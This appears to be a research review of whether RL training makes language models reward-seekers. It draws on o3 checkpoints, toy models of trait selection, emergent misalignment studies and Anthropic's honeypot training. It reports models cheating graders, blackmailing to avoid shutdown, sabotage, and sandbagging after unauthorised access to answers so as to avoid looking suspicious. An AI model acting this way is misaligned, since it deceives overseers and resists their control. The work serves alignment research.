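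The evidence that reward-seeking increases during training is weaker because it comes from one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the increase with Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3's developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to make them work reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

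Anthropic's research on its own models, which Højmark and colleagues summarise, offers some indirect support. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so some of that reward depended on the model's awareness of a grader. These results do not measure whether the model had a preference for the grader.

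The o3 checkpoints only partly fit the hypothesis of a proxy-aligned phase. A model that pursues whatever it believes the grader rewards has something like the pointer to the base objective that Hubinger and colleagues describe. In that sense, o3 moved towards the base objective with more training, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also moved away from the intended goal, which in this experiment was to keep its promises. It is unclear whether o3 pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, as in deceptive alignment, because the measure does not distinguish between the two.

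### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Training on more varied levels tended to stop game-playing agents from pursuing proxy goals, but there are theoretical reasons to think that more variety could increase reward-seeking.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues set out a general framework for such questions, called trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, where a trait is any tendency that appears in some of a model's attempts at a task. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

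The simplest such pressure is easy to calculate. Suppose a trait appears in a share $p$ of attempts, which earn an average reward of $r_1$, while the other attempts earn $r_0$. If one adjustable number $z$ sets the log-odds of the trait, the slope that training follows is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dz} = p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

Pressure from reward favours a trait only if the trait earns extra reward, so where a grader rewards exactly what the designers want, this pressure does not distinguish reward-seeking from good intentions. The pressure is also weak while the trait is rare. It is 250 times weaker when the trait's share is one in a thousand than when it is one in two, so a trait can stay almost invisible for a long time and then spread quickly.

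This calculation covers only one environment. The variety of environments matters because a habit such as checking dates in spreadsheets helps in only a few of them, whereas reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and doing that, helps in nearly all of them. For example, training might take 1,000 steps, each of which multiplies the odds of any strategy that works in that step's environment by 1.01. Every environment has its own useful habit, and reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times less likely than any of these habits.

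| Environments | Steps that reinforce each habit | Steps that reinforce reward-seeking | Odds of reward-seeking against a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7.7 to 1 |

Every row has the same total amount of training. Variety favours reward-seeking here only because practice in one environment carries over completely to the next, which may not happen in real training. In the table, a rare strategy also grows at the same rate as a common one, contrary to the formula above, so the table exaggerates how easily reward-seeking could grow when it is very rare at first.

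*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate toy model. In this model, enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. A log-log plot of the variety needed against the starting probability was roughly a straight line. The author presents this as a hypothesis about real models.

The results from games are compatible with this. Training on varied levels removed the preference for the dish because heading for it sometimes failed. A competent reward-seeker does not have this weakness, because it works out what the grader rewards in each new environment. Adding environments penalises it only where it misjudges the grader, and it can correct that by modelling the grader more accurately.

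### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit its reward may also change in ways that do not increase that reward. In the 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real training environments where such cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated settings, for example by attempting sabotage. Its scores on tests of broader misalignment rose sharply at the same point in training as its rate of cheating.

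This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for it outside a company's production training. The title of their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, indicates that they found some.

The timing matters for the proxy-alignment hypothesis because the model acquired a broad bad aim partway through training, as its reward went up, rather than starting with one that training gradually corrected. Its aims moved away from what its designers intended, and standard safety training afterwards only partly corrected this. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

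Ordinary fine-tuning, without any reward, can also produce an abrupt change. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned language models on narrowly harmful material such as bad medical advice, and the models became misaligned in much broader ways. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights so that they could follow the process closely. The direction of those weights changed suddenly during training, and this corresponded to a rapid change in behaviour. As in grokking, the change was sudden and the models generalised beyond the training examples, but here they generalised the harmful behaviour.

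Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat and earned the reward, but it was much less likely to misbehave in other settings. This is strong evidence that a reward does not determine a model's aim, since nearly the same rewarded actions led to different behaviour depending on whether the model had been told they were acceptable.

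thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, argues that a model can learn how to do something without learning to do it, as long as training keeps the two distinct. He expects the remedy to fail at least partly on sufficiently advanced systems, though he thinks the same may be true of the problem. Højmark and colleagues are more cautious, citing a study from 2026 in which inoculation still led to undesirable generalisation.

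### Teaching reasons instead of answers

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a model's aims moving towards the intended goal. Earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers call these scenarios honeypots because each tempts the model with an unethical way to achieve its goal.

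The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant resists. The researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4, tried several versions of the data, and averaged the results over honeypots about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
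| The same, with ethical reasons for resisting | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Showing the model only the right action helped little. Showing the reasons for it worked much better. The most efficient data barely resembled the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The most important step in preparing this data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to think and behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

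The most important difference between these models appeared when Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit for misconduct in a much wider range of situations than the honeypots. Training on honeypots lowered the honeypot score without reducing misconduct in the audit, whereas the model that had learned to give advice did best in the audit overall. The company's released models showed a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

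One of the methods had mostly taught the model how to behave in honeypots, though both looked about equally effective judging by the honeypots alone. This is the blue-door problem again, except that here the developers had a second test to check.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed because its safety training consisted mostly of chat, so in an unfamiliar setting it fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. They doubt that a reward taught it to blackmail. When they gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more. They therefore trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the tests. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

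When the researchers put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, those that had been trained on the constitution stayed ahead, and their behaviour kept improving. This need not contradict the o3 result, because the rewards here were for harmless behaviour, while o3's were for solving tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to hack its reward in environments that encourage it.

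Two other studies suggest that what a model learns from training depends heavily on its history. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. This is path dependence, since the fine-tuning examples alone did not determine what the models learned. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded the open model gpt-oss-20b for traits such as truthfulness. It improved in subjects outside its training and on general tests of alignment, as OpenAI had found with its own models. The same method had much weaker effects on other models, perhaps because they had less room to improve or needed better data.

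### When the model knows it is a test

All of these improvements are harder to interpret if models can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of cases where it suspects nothing, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share $q$ of the tests. The measured rate is then

$$m\,(1-q).$$

If $m$ stays at 20% while $q$ rises from 10% to 90% over training, the measured rate falls from 18% to 2%. On a graph, the model would appear to be giving up a bad aim, although its behaviour outside tests had not changed. More test scenarios of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise most of those too.

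Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test. One model's stated reason for siding with the users was that graders would reward it, so it was seeking reward through a choice that would make it look as if it wasn't. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted something less than perfect, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

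A model's written reasoning only partly reveals its aims. On tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

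Instilled beliefs avoid some of this difficulty, because the prompt contains nothing suspicious. But a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long the method will keep working. Kutasov and colleagues had a different safeguard, because the models they studied had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario and so could not have read about it. The models could still have recognised that the situation was contrived.

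Audits can also miss a serious failure simply because no test covers it, even when behaviour is improving overall. After investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, probably because of better training environments. But its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as the investigation found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

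### Matching the reward and sharing the goal

A model matches the reward when its behaviour scores well. It shares the intended goal if it would keep pursuing what its designers want even when the reward no longer favours doing so, or when its behaviour is not being scored. Better graders make matching the reward more valuable, because scoring well then requires behaving well more often, but a model that matches the reward still may not share the intended goal. A reward-seeker with a perfect grader would behave perfectly while the grader was present, but its training would not specify what it should do once the grader was gone.

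Training against bad behaviour has the same limitation. If trainers penalise a reward-seeker for breaking promises, it may come to value keeping promises, or it may learn only that this grader checks them. Either change raises the score. In earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, training against covert misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

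A single test can be misleading. Among the copies that believed the grader rewards honesty, those from the early checkpoint broke their promise 24% of the time and those from the late checkpoint 9%. A developer who had tested only these copies would have concluded that reinforcement learning was making o3 more honest.
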